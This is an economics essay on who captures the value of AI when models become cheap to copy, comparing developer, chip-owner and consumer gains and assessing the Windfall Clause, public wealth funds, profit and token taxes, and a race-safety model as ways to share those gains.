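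## Who holds the gains if models become interchangeable?

If several companies offer equally good models, none of them can charge what a sole supplier could. The models' work is still worth as much to buyers, so cheap copying removes the developer's rent without reducing that value. Who ends up with the value depends mostly on what else is scarce.

### When the price falls from $25 to $1

Suppose a developer with no rivals sells 1,000 units of AI work at $25 each, and each unit costs $1 to supply. The developer makes $24,000 after supply costs. Some buyers would have paid more than $25, and economists call the difference consumer surplus.

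Copies then appear and competition pushes the price down to $1. The same buyers save $24 on each of their 1,000 units, so they gain the $24,000 that the developer loses. The lower price also brings in work worth between $1 and $25 to buyers. If the demand curve is a straight line and $25 was the developer's most profitable price, sales double, and the extra 1,000 units give buyers $12,000 of new surplus.

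This assumes there are enough chips. If the world's chips can supply only 1,000 units, the price stays at $25 even when copies are free, because at any lower price buyers would want more than 1,000 units. Chip owners then collect the rent that used to go to the developer.

| Situation | Price | Developer's profit | Chip owners' rent | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, plentiful chips | $25 | $24,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $36,000 |
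| Free copies, chips for 1,000 units | $25 | $0 | $24,000 | $12,000 | $36,000 |
| Free copies, chips for 1,500 units | $13 | $0 | $18,000 | $27,000 | $45,000 |
| Free copies, plentiful chips | $1 | $0 | $0 | $48,000 | $48,000 |

The same arithmetic applies to a windfall. If every total in the table were 100 million times larger, the sole developer would earn $2.4 trillion and owe about $239 billion under the Windfall Function. Those earnings would be 1.9% of GWP in 2026, which the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) forecasts at about $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates. With free copies and plentiful chips, the developer would owe nothing and buyers would be $3.6 trillion better off, 15 times the lost donation. However, a charity could spend the $239 billion on the world's poorest people, whereas most of the $3.6 trillion would go to whoever buys the most AI.

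### Garicano and Saa-Requejo's theses

In their May 2026 essay *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo predict that the gains will go to the developers' suppliers and to the businesses that use AI, rather than to the developers themselves. They think investors are wrong to bet that whoever has the best model will capture the value it creates.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo's first thesis is that developers will keep competing fiercely because customers can leave so easily. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, but a business can send its requests to a different model by changing a setting. Open-weight models also limit what developers can charge. The most used Chinese model at the time, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, against $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. A developer that does make money has to spend it on the next training run. Garicano and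 Saa-Requejo compare this with EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI spent its revenue from the scanner on staying ahead, and by 1980 it needed rescuing.

The two prices are weaker evidence than they look. Claude cost nearly 22 times as much as MiniMax's model and still sold in huge quantities, which suggests that many customers did not see the two as substitutes. The point about reinvestment fits Anthropic's accounts better, since the company spent most of what it had left after paying to serve its customers on computing for research.

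Garicano and Saa-Requejo allow for an exception if a developer's models improve through use. Google beat Microsoft in search partly because more searches gave it better results, which attracted more searches. The same might happen with AI, especially in programming, and recursive self-improvement would be the extreme case. The two doubt that this will happen widely, because business customers keep the most useful data on their own servers and their contracts usually forbid developers to train on it.

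The second thesis is that suppliers have the market power that developers lack. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes advanced AI chips with a process called N3. AI chips took 9% of N3 output in 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Nvidia and the big cloud companies have reserved capacity and memory chips under multi-year contracts, so a newcomer can't simply outbid them.

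Nvidia and TSMC ration their products instead of charging all that buyers would pay. Garicano and Saa-Requejo explain this as an investment in a larger market later, but it complicates their conclusion that the rents are flowing to Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers. If TSMC sells chips for less than they are worth, part of the rent goes to the customers that hold the contracts.

The third thesis is that most organisations are not short of intelligence. A tax authority could already use AI to look for suspicious returns, but it must justify every adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a better model helps little with that. The United States spent $27 billion under the 2009 HITECH Act to digitise medical records, but more than a decade later doctors spent about half their day on those records and a quarter with patients. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 found that businesses were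 using AI agents for less than a tenth of their activity in nearly every function. Garicano and Saa-Requejo therefore expect the gains to go to organisations that manage to rebuild their work around AI.

These examples are good evidence that adoption is slow, but they don't show that adopters will keep the gains. Suppose an accounting firm charges $100 for a report that uses $25 of AI work. If the AI work falls to $1 for every firm, competition will push the price of the report towards $76 and the client will get the saving. The firm keeps the $24 only if it has something its competitors lack, such as private data, a licence, or several years' head start in learning to use AI. The gains that Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect in the "implementation layer" may therefore go to the public through lower prices.

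They recommend that middle powers, such as the European countries, jointly fund an open-weight model one or two steps behind the frontier. One reader, who had co-written an earlier proposal for a publicly funded "CERN for AI", objected in the comments that Chinese open models seemed to be falling further behind, citing CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and thought Europe should build more computing capacity. Another reader asked why Europe should pay to enter the market if selling models is going to be unprofitable, as the argument predicts. This reader thought Europe would do better to support companies that use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and benefit from the price war.

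The second objection overlooks the shared model's purpose, which is to insure against one company locking in the market or a government cutting off access. The first is harder to answer, because the strategy depends on keeping the leading developers' prices low, and a public model that falls too far behind would not stop them from raising prices.

### Profits along the supply chain

Company accounts for 2026 support the second thesis. In the quarter to October 25, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, 93% of it from data centres, and kept 67 cents of each dollar as operating profit. TSMC kept 59 cents in the third quarter, according to 郑 (2026), *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Anthropic kept about 10 cents in the first half of the year, even by a measure that leaves out the cost of paying employees in shares.

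Memory makers have also been able to raise prices. Huamani (2026), in *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*, reported that Microsoft's original plan to invest $190 billion in 2026 included about $25 billion for higher component costs. Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, called the rise in memory prices "unprecedented", according to press reports collected by Tsai (2026) in *Apple’s Q4 2026 Results*. Apple has raised its own prices and accepted lower margins. If AI data centres are bidding up the price of memory, as seems likely, some of the memory makers' gain comes from phone buyers.

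Cloud companies own the data centres and rent them out. Google Cloud's operating profit rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion in a year, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and its margin rose from 24% to 36%. Google also sells its own models through this business, so not all of the increase comes from renting out computers. Owners of power stations and of sites with a grid connection could also collect a rent as long as data centres' demand for electricity outpaces supply.

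How long these rents last depends on how fast supply grows. TSMC plans three more N3 factories and expects to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. Its chairman, C. C. Wei, said demand was still far above supply and he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow. If supply catches up with demand, the lower rows of the table of chip capacities above will apply, and the chip owners' rent will become consumer surplus.

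The suppliers' profits also depend partly on developers expecting to profit. Developers buy chips for research because they expect to earn the money back, and cloud companies build data centres because they expect developers to keep growing. If fear of copying stopped investors from funding either, chipmakers would still sell hardware for running the copies, but they could lose a large part of their sales for training new models. Cheap copying could therefore shrink the chipmakers' rent rather than simply transfer the developers' lost rent to them.

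### How investors reacted to R1 and K3

Investors feared something like this in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 seemed to show that a developer could train and run a strong model with far fewer chips. Nvidia's shares fell 17.0%. Taboga compared that episode with July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 at a price much closer to those of its American rivals. Nvidia fell only 4.6%, and the heaviest losses were at other Chinese model developers.

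| | R1, January 24–27, 2025 | K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index of large US companies | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| World semiconductor index | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | No figure | −35.1% |

Taboga interprets R1 as news about how many chips AI needs, and K3 as news that another company could sell a model near the frontier. That would explain why Zhipu and MiniMax, which depend heavily on their models, fell furthest. Meta's small rise after R1 also fits, since a company that buys many chips gains if it needs fewer.

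These are raw price changes, and Taboga does not separate the effect of either release from other news, such as company results in both periods and the renewed fighting with Iran in July. That news could have hidden part of a fall as easily as exaggerated it, so the figures do not set even an upper limit on the effect. They also depend on the dates chosen, because shares hardly reacted to R1 until several days after its release. There are no figures for Zhipu and MiniMax in 2025, so the comparison can't show whether R1 would have hurt them as badly as K3 did.

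A share price is a forecast, and the January forecast about chips was wrong. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later, and it has grown by more than 40% since. Taboga calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people use a resource more efficiently but end up using more of it in total. Customers asked for many more answers as prices fell, and newer models used more computing on each task.

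### What happened to software in the 1990s

From this evidence, Taboga concludes that open-weight models move rents along the supply chain without eliminating them. He cites open-source software as a precedent. When it spread during the 1990s, established software companies feared that nobody would pay for a product with a good free substitute, but three decades later free and paid software both flourish.

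One reason is that free and paid software often served different customers. Organisations with skilled engineers wanted code they could inspect and change, while most others wanted a finished product and somebody to call when it failed. Software companies also began to sell security, databases, consulting and support alongside their programs. Demand for software grew enormously, partly because free web-server software helped to create the commercial internet, whose businesses then needed to buy other software. Finally, the old opponents of free software got involved in it. Microsoft now supports the free operating system Linux on its cloud, and Oracle bought the company that owned MySQL, a free rival to its own database.

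OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have made similar moves, publishing open-weight models while selling something else. But Taboga notes that companies could lose heavily if their main product became free, and that open-weight models come from expensive corporate training runs, not from volunteers. A company can also stop publishing its models' weights, as Meta did with Muse Spark.

AI also differs from free software in how much of the surrounding work it could do itself, and this difference could matter more as AI improves. In the 1990s, companies could charge for writing documentation, connecting free software to customers' databases and answering support lines because the software did not do these things itself. A very capable AI could do much of that work, and copies of it could do it just as cheaply. Neither the model nor these services would then be scarce, so profits would more likely come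 from chips, energy, private data, legal responsibility and customers' trust.

The word "move" can also mislead, because rents can shrink as they move. This happens in the table of chip capacities whenever supply grows, and buyers then gain what sellers lose through lower prices. The precedent is good evidence that somebody in the industry will still make money, but much weaker evidence that any one company will make 1% of GWP.

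### Chipmakers and technology groups against the thresholds

With gross world product at $126.3 trillion, a company starts to owe money under the Windfall Function when its annual profit reaches $126 billion. This is somewhat above the $110 billion implied by Goldstein and Salib's round figure for the world economy. Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple have all passed that $126 billion threshold. Xinhua reported the figures for Microsoft in *Microsoft Q4 revenue rises 18 pct* (2026) and for Apple in *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026).

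| Company | Period | Net income | Share of 2026 GWP | Would owe as a signatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Four quarters to October 25, 2026 | $226 billion | 0.18% | $1 billion |
| Microsoft | Year to June 30, 2026 | $134 billion | 0.106% | $74 million |
| Apple | Year to September 26, 2026 | $132 billion | 0.105% | $59 million |
| TSMC | Third quarter of 2026, times four | $96 billion | 0.08% | Nothing |

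Nvidia's profit is about 30 times Anthropic's adjusted operating profit at its third-quarter rate, and a larger share of GWP than the 0.13% O'Keefe and colleagues found for Saudi Aramco in 2018. But it would have to grow more than fivefold to reach the 1% mark. At today's profits, which total $492 billion, the three companies above the lower mark would together owe about $1.1 billion.

These sums are approximate. The Clause counts profit before income taxes, while net income is profit after them, so the companies would owe somewhat more. Nvidia's total also depends on the accounting. For the quarter to April, it reported net income of $58.3 billion under standard rules and $45.5 billion by its own adjusted measure. The measure of GWP matters even more. The IMF's figure is $222.8 trillion when adjusted for the lower cost of living in poorer countries. By that measure, Nvidia barely reaches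 the threshold, and Microsoft and Apple fall well short.

Alphabet's net income would be a poor guide to what its business earns, because it includes gains and losses on investments. The company gained $99 billion in the second quarter on its stakes in SpaceX, Anthropic and other companies, then lost $8.7 billion on such stakes in the third, according to 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026). Its operating profit in the third quarter was $40.6 billion. At that rate it would make $162 billion a year, which is above the lower mark. Alphabet can gain from AI as a developer, a cloud company and a shareholder in a competitor.

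If only OpenAI and Anthropic signed a promise, none of these companies would owe anything under it. A promise covering every model developer would include Alphabet but not TSMC or memory makers such as Micron and SK Hynix. Nvidia is a borderline case because it publishes its own models, but a promise that counted only income from models would exclude nearly all of its profit. Whether Microsoft and Apple owed anything would also depend on how the promise defined a developer and which profits it counted.

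### Who may gain little

Low prices may not make up for a lost wage. Suppose cheap AI lowers a household's cost of living by 5%. A family that spends $40,000 a year gains $2,000. If one of its earners also loses a $20,000 job to AI, the family is $18,000 worse off. According to Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, estimated in October that AI would leave around 40% of jobs worldwide "either augmented or downgraded or eliminated". The figure includes people who will become more productive and perhaps better paid, so it does not measure how many will be worse off.

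Whole countries may also gain little. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) found that demand for AI was lifting countries in the technology supply chain, while war and high energy prices weighed on poorer and more vulnerable ones. Kurtenbach reports that by October 32 countries accounted for 95% of the world's growth, down from 54 in April. The United States and China accounted for more than three quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment. The war explains part of the concentration in growth, so not all of it can be attributed to AI.

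Free weights would help such countries less than it might seem. A health ministry in a poor country could download an excellent model for free, but it would still need computers, reliable electricity and staff who could fit the model into the work of its clinics. If it rented the computers abroad, part of its budget would go to the cloud companies and chipmakers that already hold much of the economic rent. The country's citizens could still benefit greatly from cheap medical advice or teaching, but their government would struggle to tax the profits because few of the companies earning them would be within its jurisdiction.

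## Which sharing arrangements would still work?

Cheap copying can leave a sharing arrangement without money only if the arrangement depends on the developer's profit. A promise by one developer depends entirely on that profit. Most alternatives draw on broader sources of money, though each has its own weakness.

| Arrangement | What it draws on | If copying is cheap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
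| Promise by one developer | Its profit above a threshold | Pays little or nothing | Voluntary |
| Promise by developers, suppliers and large users | Their combined profit | Pays while any of them earns a lot | They all have to sign |
| Shares in developers | The companies' value | Shrinks in line with that value | Depends on a few companies |
| Fund holding the whole market | Profits of all listed companies | Follows profits from one company to another | Misses gains that go to buyers |
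| Tax on profits or capital | Profits within a government's reach | Follows profits inside that reach | Companies and capital can move |
| Tax on consumption | Household spending | Changes little | Poor people pay it too |
| Tax on computing or tokens | The amount of AI people use | Grows with use | Discourages use |
| Shared access or computing | Use of the systems | Access gets cheaper | Provides no income |

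### Repairing the Windfall Clause

O'Keefe and colleagues call their schedule a first attempt, so drafters could lower the thresholds. If they divided each one by ten, the 20% rate would begin at 0.1% of GWP and the 50% rate at 1%. Four firms that each earned 0.5% of GWP would then owe a total of 0.32% of GWP, about 20 times as much as under the 2020 schedule. Nvidia would owe about $21 billion on its latest four quarters of profit, instead of $1 billion. Anthropic would still owe nothing, because its adjusted operating profit is running at $7.4 billion a year and payments would start at $12.6 billion.

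Lower thresholds make it harder to persuade companies to make the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors may lawfully sign because the expected cost is small, and a company that expects to pay $21 billion next year can't use that argument. Lower thresholds also raise little money if prices fall close to cost. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario, where four companies each earn $100 billion in a $672 trillion economy, the four would owe $1.3 billion in total.

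Another fix is to apply the schedule to the signatories' combined profit and divide the bill in proportion to what each earned. Four firms that shared a profit of 2% of GWP would then owe 0.209% of GWP, as a single firm would, rather than the 0.016% they would owe if assessed separately. If competition also cut their combined profit to 1.28%, they would owe 0.065% rather than 0.009%. This corrects for the splitting of profits but not for profits lost to lower prices.

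It also makes what each firm owes depend on its rivals' profits. A firm that earned 0.1% of GWP in an industry earning 2% would give up about a tenth of its profit, though it would owe nothing if only its own profit counted. It might refuse to sign unless everyone else did. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) suggests an assurance contract, which takes effect only once every competitor has joined. That could work with three or four developers. If copying is cheap, new competitors keep appearing, and any one of them could block the contract by staying out.

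The last repair is to cover more kinds of company. The 2020 proposal defines a firm as one that "builds or utilizes" AI, so it already covers large users. It is less clear whether it covers a company that only makes memory chips, so a new draft would need to name suppliers. On the latest figures, Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple and TSMC together earn about $588 billion a year. With a combined threshold, they would owe $4.6 billion. If the thresholds were also ten times lower, they would owe about $93 billion.

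Much of that profit has little to do with AI, though. The 2020 proposal could work without separating AI profits from other profits because only transformative AI seemed likely to push a company past 1% of GWP. With a threshold of 0.1%, the Clause would also apply to Apple's profits from selling phones.

In *The Missing Institution*, an essay for the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing AI's gains, Yelizarova argues that the original Clause is insufficient because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. One of the essay's alternatives would charge the users of AI instead. To get access to advanced AI, large companies that automate away much of their workforce would have to pay into a global fund. Yelizarova admits that this requires fragile cooperation between AI providers. Cheap copying would make that cooperation more fragile, because a company could avoid the charge by running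 an open-weight model.

### Shares in developers

A shareholder has a claim on every dollar of profit, with no threshold. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, so a 5% stake was worth $87.5 billion. If steady profits of $175 billion a year justified that price, the stake's owner would be entitled to $8.75 billion a year, about 18 times what the Clause would bring in at this year's GWP. If copying then halved the profit, the owner's share would fall to about $4.4 billion, while the Clause would pay nothing. The owner could also sell the shares before the copies appeared.

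The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, holds the largest charitable stake in a developer. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of it, then worth roughly $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. The reorganisation also ended the caps on investors' returns that OpenAI had introduced in 2019. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and anything above the caps would have gone to the non-profit. No leading developer had come closer to adopting a windfall clause. The foundation exchanged its claim on everything above the caps for a share of ordinary profits, which is a better deal if copying makes extreme profits unlikely.

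Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had personally pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Both arrangements depend heavily on how well one company does, although a foundation or a founder can reduce that risk by selling some shares and buying shares in other companies.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes spreading ownership by letting people, funds and governments worldwide buy shares in one or more AI companies. Some classes of share could carry more votes than others, and a company might limit any one country to 20%. The company's home government would regulate it but promise not to nationalise it or impose special punitive taxes. Charities and public funds could buy shares for people too poor to invest.

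Bostrom compares this with an American national project using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. If the 4.2% of people living in the United States shared the gains equally and nobody else got any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom's rough estimate for today's share ownership is slightly less unequal, at 0.90 to 0.92. In the version with several companies, Bostrom expects competition may remove a substantial part of the profits, and he counts this in the model's favour because it spreads the gains more widely.

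Buying shares at the market price is a poor way to capture a windfall that investors expect, because the price already includes it. A charity that bought Anthropic shares at a $1.75 trillion valuation would earn an unusually high return only if the company did better than the market had predicted. A fund that receives shares through a gift or a tax gets the expected profits too, because it doesn't pay for the shares.

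### Funds that own part of everything

A public fund can protect itself against copying by owning part of every large company. Norway's oil fund holds about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. If one listed company made a profit of 2% of today's GWP, the fund's share would be about $38 billion a year, or nearly $7,000 for each Norwegian. The fund would receive the same amount if four listed companies divided the profit, or if the profit went to listed chipmakers instead of developers. But it would receive nothing from gains that reach buyers as lower prices.

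Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, note that a fund also keeps its claim on a company that moves abroad, while a government relying on taxes may lose its claim. They rank proposals by how much control people would have over capital. Charitable giving, which includes the Windfall Clause, gives them none. With a basic income, they have only their votes as citizens. A wealth fund adds the state's votes as a shareholder. Universal basic capital, in which people own the assets themselves, lets them vote as shareholders and collect dividends without going through the state.

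Control matters if people lose the bargaining power that comes with their work, because a government could later cut off their income and they would have no other way to defend it. Trammell and Ho note that this may be too pessimistic, because rich countries already support many people who can't work, especially the elderly. Individual ownership also has a risk. Yelizarova describes how Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies after the Soviet Union collapsed. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers, which helped create the oligarchs.

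The most ambitious plan for a national fund is Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI services, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics would have to issue the fund enough new shares to own half the business, so a company with 100 shares would issue another 100. The fund could pay out 5% of its average value each year, and seven commissioners would vote its shares and appoint directors. At Anthropic's first-day value, half the company would be worth $875 billion and the yearly payout would be $44 billion, or about $130 for each American.

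The bill covers chips and data centres, so copying would not defeat it by moving profits from developers to their suppliers. It would not cover ordinary businesses that grow rich by using AI. Finding cash for payouts would also be difficult, because the bill does not allow payouts that require the fund to sell its shares. The money would have to come from dividends or other income, and a developer that spends most of its margin on research has little to distribute.

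Opponents worry that the transfer would discourage new investment. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, argues that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives and slow innovation. Companies might also challenge the transfer in court. O'Keefe and colleagues noted in 2020 that an American government that took shares might owe the owners compensation. If a fund tried to buy large stakes instead, a company's board could use a defence called a poison pill to stop it from acquiring more than 10% to 15% of the company.

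### What to tax

A tax on company profits is less sensitive to competition than the Windfall Function because a flat rate applies to every dollar. The four competing firms that would owe 0.009% of GWP under the Clause would owe about 0.27% in tax at the American federal rate of 21%. They would pay less in practice, since companies can deduct many costs and move profits to countries with lower rates. More than 130 countries agreed on a 15% minimum tax in 2021, but in January 2026 they exempted American-based groups from its main rules.

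Tax revenue also stays largely within the country that collects it, which is one reason O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a windfall clause as well. They would let signatories ask an independent body to replace their donation with a tax, if the tax was well designed and shared the money globally.

How much revenue a government loses to copying depends on what it taxes. The table uses the earlier example in which, unless chips are scarce, free copies cut the price of a unit of AI work from $25 to its $1 cost and raise sales from 1,000 units to 2,000.

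| Arrangement | One developer, plentiful chips | Free copies, chips for 1,000 units | Free copies, plentiful chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of developers' profit | $2,400 | $0 | $0 |
| Fund owning 10% of developers and chip owners | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |
| Tax of 10% of the price of AI work | $2,500 | $2,500 | $222 |
| Tax of $1 on each unit of AI work | $979 | $1,000 | $1,958 |

The tax on the price of AI work loses about nine tenths of its revenue when copying makes AI cheap. The tax on each unit raises twice as much as before, because people use twice as much AI. If the buyers were businesses that kept all their savings as profit, a fund that also owned 10% of those businesses would receive $4,800 in the last column. If the businesses passed the savings on to their customers, the fund would receive nothing.

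A tax on each unit does the most harm where AI is most useful to poor people. In the example, the tax doubles the price to $2, but buyers give up only 42 of 2,000 units because most of the work is worth far more than $2. If much of the demand were for work worth barely more than $1, such as basic tutoring in poor countries, the same tax could eliminate a large part of that demand. While chips are scarce, though, the tax would not raise the price, because the chip owners would pay it out of their rent.

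Governments would also need to decide what counts as a unit. Tokens are easy to count but are a poor measure of work, since one model may need twice as many as another for the same job. Developers could redesign their models to fit more text into each token. Someone running an open-weight model on a private computer might report nothing. A tax on advanced chips would be easier to collect because only a few companies make them, though a country that taxed them heavily might lose its data centres to its neighbours.

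In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood expect AI to erode taxes on wages first, and they suggest that taxes on consumption could then become a main source of revenue. Cheap copying would do little to reduce this revenue, because households that spend less on AI can spend more on other things, which the government also taxes. But people who have lost their jobs would pay these taxes too, so the government would have to return much of the money to them.

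In Korinek and Lockwood's later stage, autonomous AI systems produce most of the world's output and use a growing share of it, perhaps to build more computers. Human consumption might then be too small a part of the economy for taxes on it to fund the state, in which case governments would need to tax the AI systems directly. They compare this with harvesting a forest, where taking more now leaves less to grow. The best tax rate depends on how much people prefer income today to income later.

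### Sharing access and computing power

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing money, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing the resources needed to develop them. Cheap copying takes away profits that developers could have shared, but it gives people access to AI systems without any developer's consent.

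Sharing computing power becomes more useful when models are free, because a country with the weights but no chips has to rent chips from somebody else. But the donor still has to give up something scarce. The governments that control the chips may refuse for strategic reasons or demand political concessions. Wider access to powerful systems can also increase the risk of misuse. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with low-risk help, such as basic digital infrastructure and applications designed for development goals.

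According to The Decoder, OpenAI made a similar case for access in April 2026, when it proposed treating AI as basic to economic participation, like literacy or electricity. Access can help people earn money or do without paid services. But if AI can do a person's job more cheaply, access to the same AI will not restore their wage, because everyone else has it too.

### Is cheap AI already a form of sharing?

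Dennis and colleagues raise, among other challenges to benefit sharing, the possibility that it may be redundant if markets quickly spread the benefits of AI by themselves. Cheap copying strengthens this challenge by lowering prices. Lower prices require no treaty, fund or contract, and they reach people whom a national dividend would leave out.

Economists have a related argument about benign deflation, a general fall in prices that comes from better production. George Selgin argued in *Less Than Zero* (1997) that central banks should let prices fall when productivity rises. Anyone with a steady income can then buy more each year without asking for a raise. Claudio Borio and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements studied 38 economies over 140 years and found only a weak link between falling consumer prices and slow growth, and a stronger one between falling property prices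 and slow growth. Falling prices have a bad reputation because of the 1930s, when they came with a collapse in spending.

The argument assumes that people keep their incomes. As Yelizarova writes, cheaper goods do not make people better off if their purchasing power falls faster than prices. If a household spends 30% of its budget on things that AI makes 80% cheaper, its cost of living falls by 24%. It is better off if its income falls by 10% but worse off if its income falls by 40%. Even if those things became free, its cost of living would fall by only 30%. Some of the other things it buys, such as electricity, could become more expensive if data centres compete for them.

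Debts add to the problem because a mortgage payment stays the same when wages fall. Most central banks also aim for inflation of about 2%, so they would try to prevent a general fall in prices. AI would still become cheaper relative to other things, but more of the gain would have to reach people through higher pay, which people without jobs would not receive.

Low prices therefore share the gains with people who still have an income, but help much less those who have lost it. They also make other arrangements more affordable. If the cost of living falls by 24%, a $1,000 dividend buys what $1,316 used to buy, so a modest fund could do more good than its size suggests.

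### What a promise that never pays still does

O'Keefe and colleagues expect a company that signs the Clause to gain goodwill from employees, customers and officials well before it owes any money. But a promise is good evidence of a company's intentions only if a less sincere company would hesitate to make it. If everyone expects copying to prevent a windfall, any company can sign without expecting to pay, so outsiders learn little from the signature. A company might even point to its promise when it argues against a tax.

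The Clause could still help establish a norm that the public should share in extreme profits from AI, though companies would get no practice in paying. O'Keefe and colleagues see an advantage in a fund that holds shares from the start, because it gets companies used to sharing before the sums become very large.

Bova and colleagues give safety as another reason to sign. They build on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which firms race to develop transformative AI. Each firm has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. If there is no disaster, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, measures how bad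 a rival's victory is compared with a disaster.

Suppose the firms know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can just overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can raise its safety until these are equal, which happens at

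*s* = Δ/*e*,

or at full safety if Δ/*e* is above 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60%.

Under the Clause, the winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Let *d* be the firms' dislike of seeing the prize go to charity, on the same scale as *e*. The race then works as if enmity had fallen to

*e*′ = *e* × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*).

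If *d* is 0.3 and the winner pledges 68% of the prize, *e*′ falls to about 0.2 and the leader can choose full safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.8, even though it gives away most of the prize, because it no longer faces a 60% chance of losing everything.

Firms can also gain by signing before they know who will lead. In Bova and colleagues' standard case with two firms, each does better by pledging the whole prize if *d* is at most about 0.4. They accept an even higher *d* when the race is more dangerous, such as when there are more competitors. Once they know who is ahead, firms usually still prefer the Clause to no Clause, though the leader would like to weaken it.

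These results require much larger pledges than those in the 2020 schedule. Under that schedule, a firm that earned 2% of GWP would donate about a tenth of its profit, and a pledge of that size would raise safety in the example only from 0.40 to 0.43. The model also assumes a single winner, and Bova and colleagues leave races with several winners to future research.

Extending the example suggests that copying could make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on when it happens. If firms expect copying after the race to halve the difference between winning and losing, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.8, without any promise to share. If the runner-up copies the leader's methods during the race and halves the lead to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2. If both happen, safety stays at 0.4.

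The model also ends when the first firm succeeds, but copying would let others run the system too. If five companies each ran a copy and each independently had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all five avoided it would be 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%.

The Clause makes the race safer only by reducing what the winner keeps. Firms can think a windfall very unlikely and still behave more safely because of the Clause, as long as they expect the winner to get one. If they are certain that copying will remove the winner's windfall, the Clause has no effect on their safety in this model.

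### Who had adopted what by late 2026

By early December 2026, no leading developer had publicly signed a Windfall Clause, and the political discussion had moved to shares and public funds. OpenAI's policy paper of April 6, 2026, called for a public wealth fund, Bloomberg Government reported. The fund would give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's paper also proposed higher taxes on capital gains for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings. Anthropic has included a sovereign wealth fund among its policy ideas. Sanders's bill quotes both companies in support of such funds, though neither quotation endorses giving up half of a company.

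In June, President Trump spoke to reporters about making the public partners in the AI companies, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie...*. Sam Altman then suggested that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to an American public fund, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake...*. The government had published no details of its own plans by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The government already held shares in companies in other industries, including about 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

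Many Americans would go much further than Altman. In a survey reported in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund.

Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to invest in domestic AI start-ups and reduce its dependence on foreign AI. The fund could earn the state a return, but it has no claim on the large foreign companies where a windfall seems most likely. In August the member of parliament Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund to share the wealth more directly (*A Piece of the Machine*, 2026).

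Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may see offering shares as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making profits. If so, a public stake is partly a response to the threat of copying, and the public would take on some of the risk.

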